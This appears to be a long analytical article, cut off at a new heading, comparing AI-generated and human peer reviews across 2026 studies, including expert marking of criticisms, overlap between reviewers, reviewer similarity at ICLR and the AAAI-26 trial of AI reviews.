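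Li also says that the AI reviews they have seen are clearly worse than human ones. That experience deserves some weight, but the sample is probably biased, because 30 bullet points pasted into a form are easy to catch, while a short, perceptive review from a model may pass for a human expert's. Li acknowledges that journals can't reliably prove that AI wrote a review.

A better test of Li's view would use judges who know the papers well. The people who wrote the rapidPeer drafts could each read a human review and an AI review of their own paper, without knowing which was which, and say which one identified the most important problem. Because they might favor the review that asked for less work, the researchers could put the same question to an independent specialist who had read the paper closely.

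## Experts marking each criticism separately

When a judge prefers one whole review to another, it is hard to tell which of its criticisms were right. Marking each criticism separately shows this, but it takes a lot of expert time. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Seungone Kim of Carnegie Mellon University and colleagues recruited 45 scientists, who spent 469 hours marking 2,960 criticisms. A second scientist also marked 908 of these, making 3,868 markings in total, at about seven minutes each.

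The criticisms came from reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals, mostly *Nature Communications*. The journals had published the human reviews, and the papers' authors had posted the version the reviewers saw, so the models could review the same manuscript. Each scientist marked only papers from their own subfield.

GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote the AI reviews. They could run programs, search the web and open all of a paper's files, including supplementary material and code. The researchers blocked the publishers' websites, where the models could have found the final paper and the human reviews.

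### Three questions in order

Kim and colleagues split every review into review items, each a single criticism of one aspect of the paper. For each item, the expert answered up to three questions:

1. Is the main point correct and clearly stated? Experts were to answer no if they had even a slight doubt.
2. Is it significant, marginally significant or not significant? The last option was for points that would be better removed.
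3. Does the reviewer give enough evidence or reasoning?

Experts moved on to the next question only if the criticism passed the one before. It makes no sense to ask how important a fault is if the fault does not exist, and there is little point in checking the evidence for a complaint that should be deleted. Here is how an expert might mark four criticisms of an invented trial of a sleeping pill:

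| Criticism | Correct? | Significant? | Enough evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The paper does not say how many patients dropped out (page 6 does) | No | not asked | not asked |
| The drug's name is misspelt in the abstract | Yes | Marginally | Yes |
| The sleep trackers are unreliable (true, but the reviewer gives no reason) | Yes | Yes | No |
| The patients on the drug were ten years younger, according to the paper's own table | Yes | Yes | Yes |

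Only the last criticism passes all three tests, because a pass requires the highest mark for significance.

After marking the items, the expert chose the best and worst of the paper's human reviews. The "top-rated human" in the results is therefore a different person for each paper. The figures below are averages in which every paper counts equally:

| Reviewer | Correct | Significance (0 to 2) | Enough evidence | Passed all three |
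|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |

All three models made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human, but a larger share of their criticisms passed all three tests. GPT-5.2's lead in that share is unlikely to be due to chance (the 95% interval runs from 3 to 20 percentage points), while Claude's and Gemini's leads are small enough that they could be.

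### Wrong more often but still ahead

The combined measure gives a criticism no credit for being correct if it is also minor. Kim and colleagues publish the counts behind their averages, which show where each reviewer's criticisms dropped out:

| Out of every 100 criticisms | Top-rated human | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or unclear | 6 | 13 |
| Correct, but better removed | 15 | 7 |
| Correct, but only marginally significant | 29 | 21 |
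| Correct and significant, but short of evidence | 2 | 0 |
| Passed all three tests | 48 | 59 |

GPT-5.2's criticisms were wrong about twice as often as the human's, a difference of 7 in every 100. But only 28 in every 100 of GPT-5.2's criticisms were minor, compared with 44 of the human's, so a larger share of GPT-5.2's were both correct and significant.

This way of scoring treats a wrong criticism and a remark about a typo as equally worthless, but a wrong criticism is usually worse because somebody has to spend time refuting it. If each wrong criticism cancels one good one, GPT-5.2 is still ahead of the top-rated human, by 46 (59 − 13) to 42 (48 − 6). If each cancels two, the human is ahead by 36 to 33. Claude and Gemini fall behind the top-rated human even when a wrong criticism cancels only one good one.

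The combined measure is also a percentage, so it does not show how much useful criticism a paper received. The top-rated human made about ten criticisms per paper and GPT-5.2 made about four. Experts gave full marks 544 times to criticisms by the top-rated humans and 259 times to those by GPT-5.2. An author who wanted as many good criticisms as possible, and didn't mind sorting through minor ones, would have been better off with the top-rated human.

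### The experts' overall verdicts

The experts also said which AI reviews matched or exceeded the best and the worst human review of the paper as a whole:

| AI reviewer | Matched or exceeded the top-rated human | Matched or exceeded the lowest-rated human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48.6% | 73.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.1% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 30.3% | 59.6% |

Kim and colleagues call these win rates, but they count a tie as a full win. If ties counted as half, as they do in a preference rate, GPT-5.2 would score less than 48.6% against the top-rated human. So the experts probably preferred the best human review somewhat more often than GPT-5.2's, even though GPT-5.2 was almost 12 points ahead on the combined measure.

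The verdicts and the item scores rank the three models in the same order, but they differ on how the models compare with people, so the verdicts track the scores less closely than the researchers say. Claude's criticisms passed all three tests more often than the top-rated human's, yet experts thought its review was as good as the human's on fewer than a third of the papers.

The most likely reason is the number of criticisms. A review with five good criticisms out of ten can seem better than one with three out of four, even though its percentage is lower. Experts may also have given more weight to errors than the combined measure does. If a reviewer says a paper omits something it plainly contains, readers trust the rest of the review less.

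### What the models got wrong

Experts could add comments in their own words. Kim and colleagues found 260 comments that described a weakness of the AI reviews and sorted them into 16 types. The most common type, with 54 comments, was ignorance of what is normal in a subfield.

For example, GPT-5.2 criticized a particle physics paper for omitting details that outsiders would need to reproduce its analysis. The expert agreed that the details were missing but called the criticism irrelevant because the experiment took place at CERN, the European physics laboratory. CERN keeps this material internally and does not expect authors to publish it.

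But a criticism can be valid even when it objects to something specialists consider normal. Claude objected that an ecology paper projected species losses of up to 89% using models whose main factors explained only 5% to 36% of the variation in biodiversity. The expert wrote, "I think the AI does not understand how hard ecology is!" and added that 36% was impressive. That figure may well be impressive for ecology and still be too low to support a global forecast, and an outsider can help by pointing out a problem that specialists have stopped noticing.

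Another 37 comments were about criticisms that wrongly said something was missing from the paper. For example, Claude claimed that a study of future air pollution in China had ignored a known bias in climate models, which tend to underestimate fine particles there. The paper described its correction for this bias in eight lines, including an equation.

Kim and colleagues attribute such mistakes to long files. When a model had read more than it could hold at once, the software replaced the earlier material with a summary, which could lose details. This explanation is plausible, since the average manuscript had about 8,800 words and some papers came with thousands of code files, but it probably does not account for every mistake. For example, Gemini claimed that a paper on brain scanning did not describe its scanning methods, apparently because the description had no subheading of its own.

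In 46 comments, the models made too much of small issues or asked for more than the authors could reasonably provide. GPT-5.2 criticised an optics experiment because readers could not fully reproduce how its authors had fitted curves to their measurements. The authors had released all their data and averaged repeated measurements, and the expert asked, "What else could authors do?"

*Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026), a study of 20 computer architecture submissions, found something similar. Its AI reviewer raised many non-issues. When the AI made the same point as a human reviewer, it almost never treated it as less serious than the human did.

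The prompt given to the models is partly responsible for some of the complaints in the CMU study. In 24 comments, experts objected that an AI review was vague, was long-winded or did not suggest a remedy. The prompt required each item to have exactly two parts, a claim and its evidence, and required a comment of five to seven sentences on each piece of evidence. This left no obvious place for a remedy and made it hard to be brief.

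The experts also wrote 132 comments about strengths, most often about statistics and methods. In one case, GPT-5.2 opened the code for a paper on predicting which proteins interact. Researchers are supposed to set some data aside to test a finished model, but this program used the test results to choose which version to keep, so the reported accuracy was probably too high. An expert confirmed the fault. Another expert was impressed that GPT-5.2 had read a different paper's code, and admitted to not doing so regularly because it takes so much time.

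Kim and colleagues say that humans do not share the 16 weaknesses, but their evidence does not establish this. They sorted comments about the AI reviews and made no matching list for the human reviews. King and Worthington found that people misread papers too.

### How fair was the marking?

The models could list at most five criticisms per paper, while the human reviewers had no limit. Kim and colleagues call this a stricter bar for the AI. The limit reduced the number of good criticisms the models could make, but it probably raised the percentage that passed. The prompt also told the models to report only significant issues and warned them that experts would check their claims. The human reviewers were writing for a journal, which expects reviewers to report minor problems such as typos too.

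Suppose a human reviewer makes ten criticisms and five of them pass all three tests, for a score of 50%. If asked for only their five most important points, the same reviewer might have scored close to 100%. The researchers count each paper equally, which stops one very long review from dominating the results but doesn't remove this problem. It would have been fairer to have the human reviewers, or independent experts, pick out the five most important points in each human review.

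A later experiment suggests that raising the limit on criticisms need not lower a model's percentage. The researchers built a benchmark from 78 of the papers, with an AI judge in place of the experts. When GPT-5.4 could make up to five criticisms per paper, it averaged 3.6, and 93.8% of them passed all three tests. When it could make up to fifteen, it averaged 7.35, and 95.5% passed.

However, the AI judge seems to be much more lenient than the experts. It passed 88.9% of a new set of criticisms by GPT-5.2, whereas experts had passed 60.0% of the original set. The agent software had changed slightly, but hardly enough to explain the difference. The result for GPT-5.4 is therefore weak evidence about what experts would think.

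The marking was not blind either. The form labelled the reviews "AI Reviewer 1" and so on, and the AI criticisms had a distinctive layout with headings, quotations and comments. This could have biased the results for or against the AI reviews. An expert who distrusts AI might look harder for mistakes in them, while another expert might be impressed by how much the AI had read.

The layout probably helped the models on the question about evidence. Each AI criticism had to quote the paper or another source and explain the quotation, whereas the human criticisms were single paragraphs cut from longer reviews. The layout may also have raised the models' marks for significance, since a fault looks more important when the reviewer spends several paragraphs explaining why it matters. Zancanaro and colleagues dealt with this by putting every review into the same format before the editors saw it.

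The human reviews seem to have been split thoroughly. In *Twice-Told Critiques*, Gusev (2026) used a newer model to extract the criticisms from 218 of these reviews. The model found at least one criticism in 96.7% of the 1,930 items, and fewer than 1% of the criticisms it found fell outside the items.

### How often the experts agreed

Two experts marked every criticism of 27 papers and gave the same answer on significance only 59.9% of the time. They would have agreed about 42% of the time by chance, given how often they used each answer.

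Random disagreement among the experts tends to hide differences between reviewers rather than create them, so it can't explain GPT-5.2's lead by itself. But that lead comes mostly from GPT-5.2's marks for significance, which the experts judged least consistently. If most experts preferred criticisms with long explanations, averaging their answers would not remove the effect of that preference.

On correctness, the experts agreed 85.8% of the time. This sounds much better, but they marked nearly nine criticisms in ten as correct, so they would have agreed about 80% of the time by chance. Kim and colleagues report two statistics that correct for chance in different ways. One, Gwet's AC1, rates the agreement as almost perfect. The other, Cohen's kappa, rates it as only fair. Kappa is defined as

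kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

From the published values, one can estimate how often a second expert confirmed that a criticism was wrong, assuming that the two experts were about equally strict:

| | Human criticisms | AI criticisms |
|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement on correctness | 84.7% | 87.6% |
| Kappa | 0.12 | 0.47 |
| Chance agreement | 83% | 77% |
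| Share that each expert marked wrong | 10% | 14% |
| Share that both experts marked wrong | 2% | 7% |
| Chance that the second expert agrees a criticism is wrong | about 20% | about 54% |

When one expert marked a human criticism as wrong, the other usually disagreed. With AI criticisms, the second expert agreed slightly more than half the time. The AI errors were therefore easier to recognise, perhaps because many were claims that something was missing, which anyone can disprove by finding it in the paper. The agreement makes it less likely that the models' lower marks for correctness came from a few unusually strict experts, though it doesn't rule out that most of the experts were suspicious of AI.

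A few of the errors also came from the set-up and could not occur in a review of a new manuscript. The papers were already published, some of them years earlier, so a model could cite research that did not exist when they were submitted. One expert thought Claude's claims about a physics paper were fine, but marked the criticism as wrong because it relied on a study published two years after the paper.

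### Newer models

Developers have since replaced all three models. Kim and colleagues tested some of the successors on their benchmark, which combines the share of a model's criticisms that pass with the share of good human criticisms that the model also makes. The newer models scored no higher. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 50.5%, compared with 50.9% for Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 41.4%, compared with 47.4% for GPT-5.2.

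These scores are a poor measure of whether the reviews improved, because they depend on the lenient AI judge and don't count good criticisms that no human reviewer made. When experts marked the original reviews, about a quarter of the AI criticisms were ones no human reviewer had made, and most of those were correct.

Later models may make fewer false claims, since Claude Opus 4.8 had a lower error rate than the human reviewers in King and Worthington's study. That study used a narrower standard for an error and papers from different fields, but the gap in correctness still seems more likely to have shrunk than grown since these three models. The problem with subfield norms may last longer, because specialists often don't write them down.

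### What each side criticises

Other studies from 2026 compare the kinds of criticism that people and models make, without having experts judge whether each criticism is right. Most use reviews from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews.

*Beyond Human-Likeness* (Yang, Thelwall and He, 2026) compared human reviews of 11,560 ICLR papers with reviews by Gemma3-27B, a fairly small open model from Google. Gemma listed about 13.5 weaknesses per review and the human reviewers about 6.9. The researchers counted a weakness as higher-order if it concerned the paper's ideas, contribution or awareness of its own limits, rather than a missing fact or a problem with a procedure. Higher-order weaknesses made up 45.1% of the human criticisms and 37.9% of Gemma's.

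Gemma's criticisms were more fully argued than people's. The researchers scored each criticism from 1 for a bare claim to 5 for addressing a counterargument, with intermediate scores for giving evidence and explaining why it matters. Gemma's criticisms averaged 1.75 and people's averaged 1.58.

They also tried a second prompt on 600 papers. It told Gemma to concentrate on what expert reviewers tend to care about, such as the importance of the problem and whether the evidence supports the claims:

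| | Human reviewers | Gemma, ordinary prompt | Gemma, expert prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-order weaknesses | 44.6% | 37.7% | 40.6% |
| Depth of argument (1 to 5) | 1.58 | 1.77 | 2.96 |
| Questions that guide a revision | 43.7% | 36.4% | 30.7% |

The expert prompt changed Gemma's choice of criticisms only a little, but it greatly changed how Gemma argued for them. A reader who judges reviews by their arguments could easily mistake this change for better judgement. The CMU experts, who saw several paragraphs of argument for each AI criticism, may have faced the same difficulty.

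Gemma also labelled the weaknesses. In a check of 150, its labels matched a person's 78% of the time on whether a weakness was higher-order. Labels from a second model, Qwen3-32B, matched people's more often, and most of the main differences between the human and AI reviews remained when Yang and colleagues used those labels instead. A stronger reviewer than Gemma might produce different criticisms. A higher-order criticism is also not necessarily a better one, since a wrong formula can ruin a paper with excellent ideas.

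The CMU experts found the models too demanding, perhaps partly because models ask for different kinds of changes than human reviewers do. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* compared reviews of 50 ICLR papers and 31 *Nature Communications* papers. Human reviewers more often asked for clarifications or revisions to the text, while the models more often asked for further experiments or analyses. A new experiment may take months, much longer than clarifying a paragraph. GPT-5 also raised a median of 36 points per review, compared with 11 for human reviewers.

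The models recommended something for at least 97% of the weaknesses they listed, while people did so for 69%. This may not conflict with Yang and colleagues' finding that human reviewers give more guidance on revision, because that study measured guidance only in the questions reviewers put to authors, not in their lists of weaknesses, and used a weaker model than GPT-5.

Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, used stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) on 300 ICLR papers. They grouped the weaknesses by meaning into 14 themes. Criticism that a paper had compared its method with too few existing ones was more common in the models' reviews, while criticism of a method's computing costs was more common in the human reviews.

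The models also had trouble telling good papers from outstanding ones. The sample contained equal numbers of rejected papers, papers accepted as posters and papers chosen for a talk, which is a greater honour. The median human ratings for the three groups were 4, 5.33 and 6.5 out of 10. GPT-5.4 and Claude each gave medians of 4, 6 and 6, and Gemini gave 6, 8 and 8. The human reviewers had an advantage because the conference used their ratings when choosing papers for talks.

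## Whether humans and models find the same problems

Two critics with equal scores may have found the same faults or entirely different ones. An editor choosing reviewers needs to know which, because even a good second critic adds little by repeating what the first one found.

### When two criticisms match

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim and colleagues took the criticisms that their 45 scientists had marked and compared them with one another. They divided each review item into a target (the part of the paper it concerns), a criticism (what is wrong with that part) and the evidence for it. Two items matched if they had the same target and criticism, even if they cited different evidence.

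In their example, one reviewer says that a paper's second figure lacks error bars, and another says that its colour scheme is inaccessible. These are different problems, because changing the colours doesn't show how uncertain the results are. A third reviewer who also asks for error bars has found the same problem as the first, even if the third quotes a different sentence from the methods section.

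A single AI reviewer commented on the same target as 64.2% of a human reviewer's items, compared with 43.8% for another human reviewer. Under the stricter standard, which requires the same criticism, the figures fell to about 27% and 25.8%. The AI reviewer looked at more of the same places as the first human than the second human did, but agreed only slightly more often about what was wrong there.

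*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) compares which paragraphs human reviewers and three AI systems criticised, regardless of what the criticisms were. Across 70 papers, both groups commented on about 23% of the paragraphs that at least one group criticised. In some of those shared paragraphs, the two groups may have raised different problems, as when one asks for error bars in a figure and the other asks for better colours.

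Researchers also report matches either as a share of one reviewer's criticisms or as a share of all possible pairs that take one criticism from each review. The two percentages can be very different. Suppose two reviewers make ten criticisms each and have three in common. The overlap is 30% by the first method but 3% by the second, because only three of the 100 possible pairs match.

### GPT-4 in 2023

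Early results suggested that a model could stand in for one more human reviewer. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?*, compared GPT-4's comments with published human reviews from 15 *Nature* journals and the ICLR machine-learning conference:

| | GPT-4's comments that a given human reviewer also made | A human reviewer's comments that another human also made |
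|---|---|---|
| *Nature* journals (3,096 papers) | 30.85% | 28.58% |
| ICLR (1,709 papers) | 39.23% | 35.25% |

To keep long human reviews from distorting the comparison, the researchers counted only as many of the first human's comments as GPT-4 had made on the same paper. GPT-4 was at a disadvantage because it could process only about the first 6,500 tokens of each paper, roughly half of an average *Nature* article.

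A model's comments could overlap heavily with human reviews if they were complaints that fit almost any paper, such as asking for more data. To test for this, Liang and colleagues matched GPT-4's comments on one paper with human reviews of a different paper. For the *Nature* journals, the second paper came from the same journal and broad field. The overlap fell to 0.43% for those journals and 3.91% for ICLR, so most of the matches depended on the paper's content.

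Equal overlap doesn't mean equal quality. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) points out that a criticism made only by the AI or only by the human may be an insight or a mistake. The CMU study can partly separate insights from mistakes because experts had marked the criticisms.

### What one model covers, and what three cover

Kim and colleagues found that one AI reviewer covered 26.9% of a human reviewer's items, about the same share as another human did. The AI reviews averaged only 4.2 items, compared with 8.8 for the human reviews, so a typical AI item was more likely than a typical human item to repeat a given human reviewer's point.

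The other 26.0% of AI items matched nothing in any of the paper's human reviews. Experts marked 81.8% of them correct, compared with 84.4% of the AI items that a human had also raised. This suggests that most of the problems only the models raised were real. The unmatched items were somewhat less valuable, since 48.1% passed all three of the experts' tests, compared with 54.8% of the matched items.

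All three models together covered 46.3% of the human items. To see whether that is a lot, suppose that each model has a 26.9% chance of raising any given item, whatever the other two do. The chance that all three miss it is 0.731³, or about 39%, so together they would cover

1 − (1 − 0.269)³ ≈ 61%

The real figure is about 15 percentage points lower because the models often raised the same items as one another.

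The pair rates also show this repetition. Items from two different AI models matched in 20.9% of pairs, and items from two different human reviewers matched in 3.4%. This sixfold gap exaggerates the difference, because shorter reviews give higher pair rates. Two human reviews of average length make about 77 pairs of items, with 2.6 matches, while two AI reviews make about 18 pairs, with 3.7 matches. Relative to the length of the reviews, the models repeated each other about three times as much as people did.

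GPT-5.4 compared all 65,704 pairs because there were too many for experts to compare by hand. It was right on most of 164 test pairs, but it wrongly matched three of the 94 non-matching pairs. A false-match rate of 3% matters when real matches are about equally rare. GPT-5.4 matched 6.0% of the human pairs, which the researchers lowered to 3.4% (95% interval 0 to 7.7%) to allow for its mistakes. The interval for AI pairs is 16.2% to 25.4%. The human figure is therefore uncertain, but the models clearly repeated one another more than the humans did.

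### Blind spots or hard problems?

It is tempting to blame the whole shortfall from 61% to 46% on blind spots that the models share. But critics who work independently also fall short of 61% if some problems are harder to find than others. All of them find the easy problems, which wastes effort, and all of them tend to miss the hard ones. Two invented cases fit the real numbers about equally well:

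| | Chance that each model raises an item | One model covers | Three models cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some items are harder | 75% for a quarter of the items, 11% for the rest | 27% | 47% |
| The models share a blind spot | 52% for just over half of the items, 0% for the rest | 27% | 46% |

In the first case, a fourth AI reviewer would still occasionally find more of the hard items. In the second, adding more similar models would never cover more than about 52% of the human items, and the journal would need a person or a very different model to find the rest.

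Evidence suggests that difficulty accounts for some of the shortfall. In the *Nature* reviews that Liang and colleagues studied, GPT-4 raised 11% of the points that only one human reviewer had made, 21% of those that two had made and 32% of those that three or more had made. The points that several reviewers made were presumably more obvious. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* reports a similar pattern by importance. GPT-5 covered 46% of the human concerns classed as essential, 34% of those classed as recommended and 12% of those classed as minor.

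The CMU models could list at most five criticisms per paper, so they may have noticed minor problems but left them out to make room for others. Such omissions can't explain the whole shortfall, though, because a gap remains among the human items that passed all three of the experts' tests. One model covered 36.3% of these items and three covered 59.2%. Three independent models would have covered about 74%, or 15 points more.

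The five-problem limit may also have made the models look more alike than they are. Three reviewers who can each name only five problems will often choose the same serious ones, whereas a person who lists 20 will include some that nobody else thought of.

The evidence that models miss the same kinds of problems comes mainly from judgements about a paper as a whole. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, human reviewers raised an average of nine concerns per paper about matters such as scope, novelty and motivation that none of the three AI systems raised. People made 80% of the criticisms of this kind. GPT-4 had the same weakness in 2023, when it was about 11 times less likely than people to comment on novelty. People who use models may also pick up this weakness. *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that reviews apparently written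 with a model's help gave less attention to originality than other reviews did.

Both explanations are probably partly right, but the published figures don't show how much each contributes. One could find out by giving the same papers to a larger group of people and checking whether they also missed the items that all three models missed. If they raised those items as often as any others, the models would have a blind spot. If they rarely raised them, the items would be hard to find, or perhaps not worth raising.

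### Similarity in real conference reviews

The CMU researchers asked models for reviews, but many reviewers now use models on their own initiative. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) examines all 75,800 reviews of the 19,490 papers under review at ICLR 2026. A detector had classed 15,899 of the reviews, or 21%, as fully AI-generated. The team also had models write new reviews of 60 of the papers.

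They measured similarity with embeddings, which turn each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar wording and meaning get similar lists. A score of 1 means that the two lists point in exactly the same direction. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores:

| Reviews compared | AI reviews | Human or other reviews | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
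| Real ICLR reviews of different papers | 0.486 | 0.467 | 0.29 |
| New AI reviews of the same paper | 0.882 | 0.811 | 1.47 |
| New GPT-5.1 reviews of different papers | 0.646 | 0.470 | 3.55 |
| New Claude Sonnet 4.5 reviews of different papers | 0.553 | 0.470 | 1.41 |

The effect in the real reviews is small. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a d of 0.29 means that a random pair of AI reviews is more alike than a random pair of the others about 58% of the time. For a d of 1.47, the figure is about 85%. The larger effects come from reviews all generated with the same prompt, which Baumann and colleagues concede made them more alike. The real reviewers presumably used many prompts and models. But the comparison group of real reviews included some that people had written with AI help, which may have made the difference look smaller.

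Similar embeddings also don't prove that two reviews make the same criticisms, as the researchers acknowledge. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers, but the question may have ended differently each time. So a model can sound repetitive and still pass the test in which Liang and colleagues swapped the papers.

Gusev avoids this by having a model list the problems in each review and match them across reviews. The overlap between two reviews is the number of problems they share divided by the number in the shorter list. The average overlap between reviews of the same paper rose from 12.0% at ICLR 2026 to 21.3% at ICLR 2027. A third review added an average of 6.12 new problems to the first two in 2026 and 5.46 in 2027, although reviews had not become shorter.

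AI use seems to explain part of the increase in overlap between reviews. Two reviews that a detector flagged as likely to contain AI text overlapped by 4.5 percentage points more than two unflagged reviews of the same paper. Style probably explains only part of this gap, because when a model rewrote old human reviews without changing their content, the measured overlap rose by less than one percentage point. But the overlap between unflagged reviews also rose, from 10.8% to 14.5%. Some of those reviewers may have taken ideas from a model and written them in their own words, which the detector would miss.

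Either way, a conference that invites only human reviewers may still lose some of the variety it expects from them.

Baumann and colleagues argue that this loss matters because people's mistakes differ and partly cancel out when an editor combines several reviews, while models trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes. If three models all criticize a particle physics paper for omitting details that CERN never publishes, an editor who counts this as three independent objections may reject a sound paper. Baumann and colleagues also found that AI reviewers tended to give a paper higher scores after a model reworded it.

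How much a model's reviews repeat each other depends partly on how developers build the reviewer. *ScholarPeer* (2026) describes a system in which several AI agents search the literature and question the paper, so that repeated runs follow different lines of enquiry. The system's reviews scored 0.31 on a measure of diversity, compared with 0.43 for human committees and at most 0.02 for models trained specifically to write reviews.

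### Mixed panels

Kim and colleagues used 53 of their papers to work out what authors would receive from different panels of three reviewers. They call an item unique if no other reviewer on the panel made the same criticism. The last column is an estimate from their figures of how many different problems each panel raised, assuming that two or three reviewers made each repeated criticism once:

| Panel | Items per paper | Unique items | Unique items that passed all three tests | Different problems (estimate) |
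|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three people | 25.8 | 11.5 | 3.9 | 16 to 19 |
| Two people, one AI | 21.4 | 10.9 | 3.9 | 14 to 16 |
| One person, two AIs | 17.1 | 8.5 | 3.5 | 11 to 13 |
| Three AIs | 12.7 | 3.1 | 1.8 | 6 to 8 |

When an AI reviewer replaced one of the three human reviewers, authors lost almost nothing on these measures and had about four fewer items to read. Replacing all three cut the number of good unique items by more than half.

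The column of unique items makes the all-AI panel look worse than it was. If all three models point out the same fatal flaw, the authors learn about it, but the column doesn't count it. Even when each problem is counted once, the all-AI panel raised fewer than half as many problems as the human panel. Much of that gap comes from the limit of five items per model, so an all-AI panel with longer reviews might do better.

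An editor could also keep all three human reviewers and add an AI reviewer. If 26% of its 4.2 items are new, it adds about one criticism per paper that none of the human reviewers made. That criticism is correct about four times in five and passes all three of the experts' tests about half the time. A second AI reviewer would probably add less, because some of its new points would repeat the first's. An editor who can then pay for one more review might do better to choose another person, particularly one who can judge whether the paper's central idea is new.

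## Surveys and records from live use

Some conferences and software companies already use AI critics in their ordinary work. Their records cover far more critiques than most experiments do, and these critiques have real consequences, since one may help get a paper rejected or keep a faulty program from reaching customers. But people usually know which critic is a machine, and they choose whether to answer a survey. The records also mostly show what people thought of a critique or did about it, not whether it was right.

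### One AI review for every paper

The largest trial was at AAAI-26, a major AI conference, in late 2025. The organisers gave each of the 22,977 papers in full review one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*). The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations and did not replace any human reviewer. Generating all of them took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper, paid by OpenAI as a sponsor.

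OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the reviews in stages. It first examined five aspects of a paper separately: its story (whether the evidence supports the main claim), presentation, experiments, correctness and significance. It could run code to check experiments and mathematics, and search the web for related work. It then drafted a review, checked the draft for claims the paper didn't support, and revised it.

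The stages made the system better at finding errors. When Biswas and colleagues planted 783 errors in papers from the previous year's conference, the full system caught 64% of them, compared with 43% for a single prompt. It did worst on errors about a paper's significance, catching 45%. The stage that checked only significance had caught 53%, so the final review omitted some of the errors found at that stage.

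Authors and committee members (the reviewers and the senior researchers who oversee them) could fill in a questionnaire about each review, human or AI. They rated statements from -2 for "strongly disagree" to 2 for "strongly agree", and the organisers received 5,834 responses. These are the differences between the average ratings, with a minus sign where the AI reviews did worse:

| What the statement was about | Lead of the AI reviews |
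|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors | +0.67 |
| Raising points the respondent had not considered | +0.61 |
| Suggesting improvements to the presentation | +0.54 |
| Suggesting improvements to the research design | +0.49 |
| Thoroughness | +0.48 |
| Avoiding wrong or unhelpful suggestions | -0.11 |
| Avoiding technical errors in the review itself | -0.22 |
| Not overemphasising minor issues | -0.38 |

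The AI reviews led on six of the nine criteria. The table omits one of these six, apparently how accurately a review conveyed the paper's significance. A lead of 0.67 is equivalent to two thirds of respondents moving up one step, for example from "neutral" to "agree".

Respondents to the AAAI survey thought the AI reviews found more errors than human reviews but also made more, much as CriticGPT did with code in 2024. King and Worthington's check of individual claims suggested that AI reviews made fewer mistakes than human ones, but it tested a newer model, and the AAAI survey recorded only impressions.

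### Who answered the survey

The leads are less precise than 5,834 responses would suggest, because different mixes of people rated the two kinds of review. Authors supplied 65% of the responses about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews. Suppose authors, whose own work is under criticism, rated every review 0 for thoroughness, and committee members rated every review 1. The pooled average would be about 0.71 for AI reviews and 0.35 for human ones, even though neither group saw any difference between them.

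Biswas and colleagues also compared the ratings within each group, which avoids this problem. They report that authors favoured the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did.

One reason could be that the human reviewers scored the papers and the AI did not. Authors may be reluctant to call reviewers thorough when those reviewers have just recommended rejection. However, authors whose papers were accepted also rated the AI reviews as more thorough, so resentment about rejection can't be the whole explanation.

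The respondents also chose to take part. Authors sent in 575 responses about AI reviews, which covered at most one paper in 40. The AI label could also sway their answers, a problem that the blind comparisons of whole reviews avoid. Nearly 58% of respondents said that before the process began they had expected AI reviews to be useful, compared with 17% who had not.

Li points out that the AI reviews in the trial also benefited because authors did not have to answer them point by point. A long list of suggestions is more welcome when authors can ignore most of it. That freedom also weakens the suspicion that authors simply prefer whichever review requires less work, because optional suggestions require none.

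### What the AI reviews added

Some questions asked what the AI review contributed next to the human ones:

| Statement | Respondents | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| It found concerns a human reviewer would have had difficulty catching | Committee | 46.6% | 21.3% |
| It overlooked points a human reviewer would likely have caught | Committee | 49.4% | 14.0% |
| It changed my evaluation or interpretation of the paper | Committee | 13.8% | 55.6% |
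| It raised important points that the human reviews omitted | Authors | 34.4% | 37.6% |

Biswas and colleagues conclude that AI and human reviewers complement each other. The first two answers support this, though it is hard to judge how difficult a fault was to find once someone has pointed it out.

The 13.8% is harder to interpret. The AI may have raised mostly minor points, but even a serious criticism can leave an evaluation unchanged if the reviewer already disliked the paper or had otherwise made up their mind.

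The authors' answer is more informative because they could compare the AI review with the human reviews of the same paper. Slightly more of them disagreed than agreed that the AI review had raised important points the human reviews had omitted. This is consistent with the AI's large lead on raising points the authors hadn't considered, since a point can be new to an author without being important.

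Written comments showed the same pattern. Among the 320 usable ones, the most common complaint about the AI reviews was poor judgement of a paper's novelty, significance and impact, followed by nitpicking and excessive length. A check of 1,356 citations in 100 of the reviews found no invented references, a common worry about AI writing. The only mistake was a real paper listed under the wrong venue.

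### Authors who preferred human reviewers

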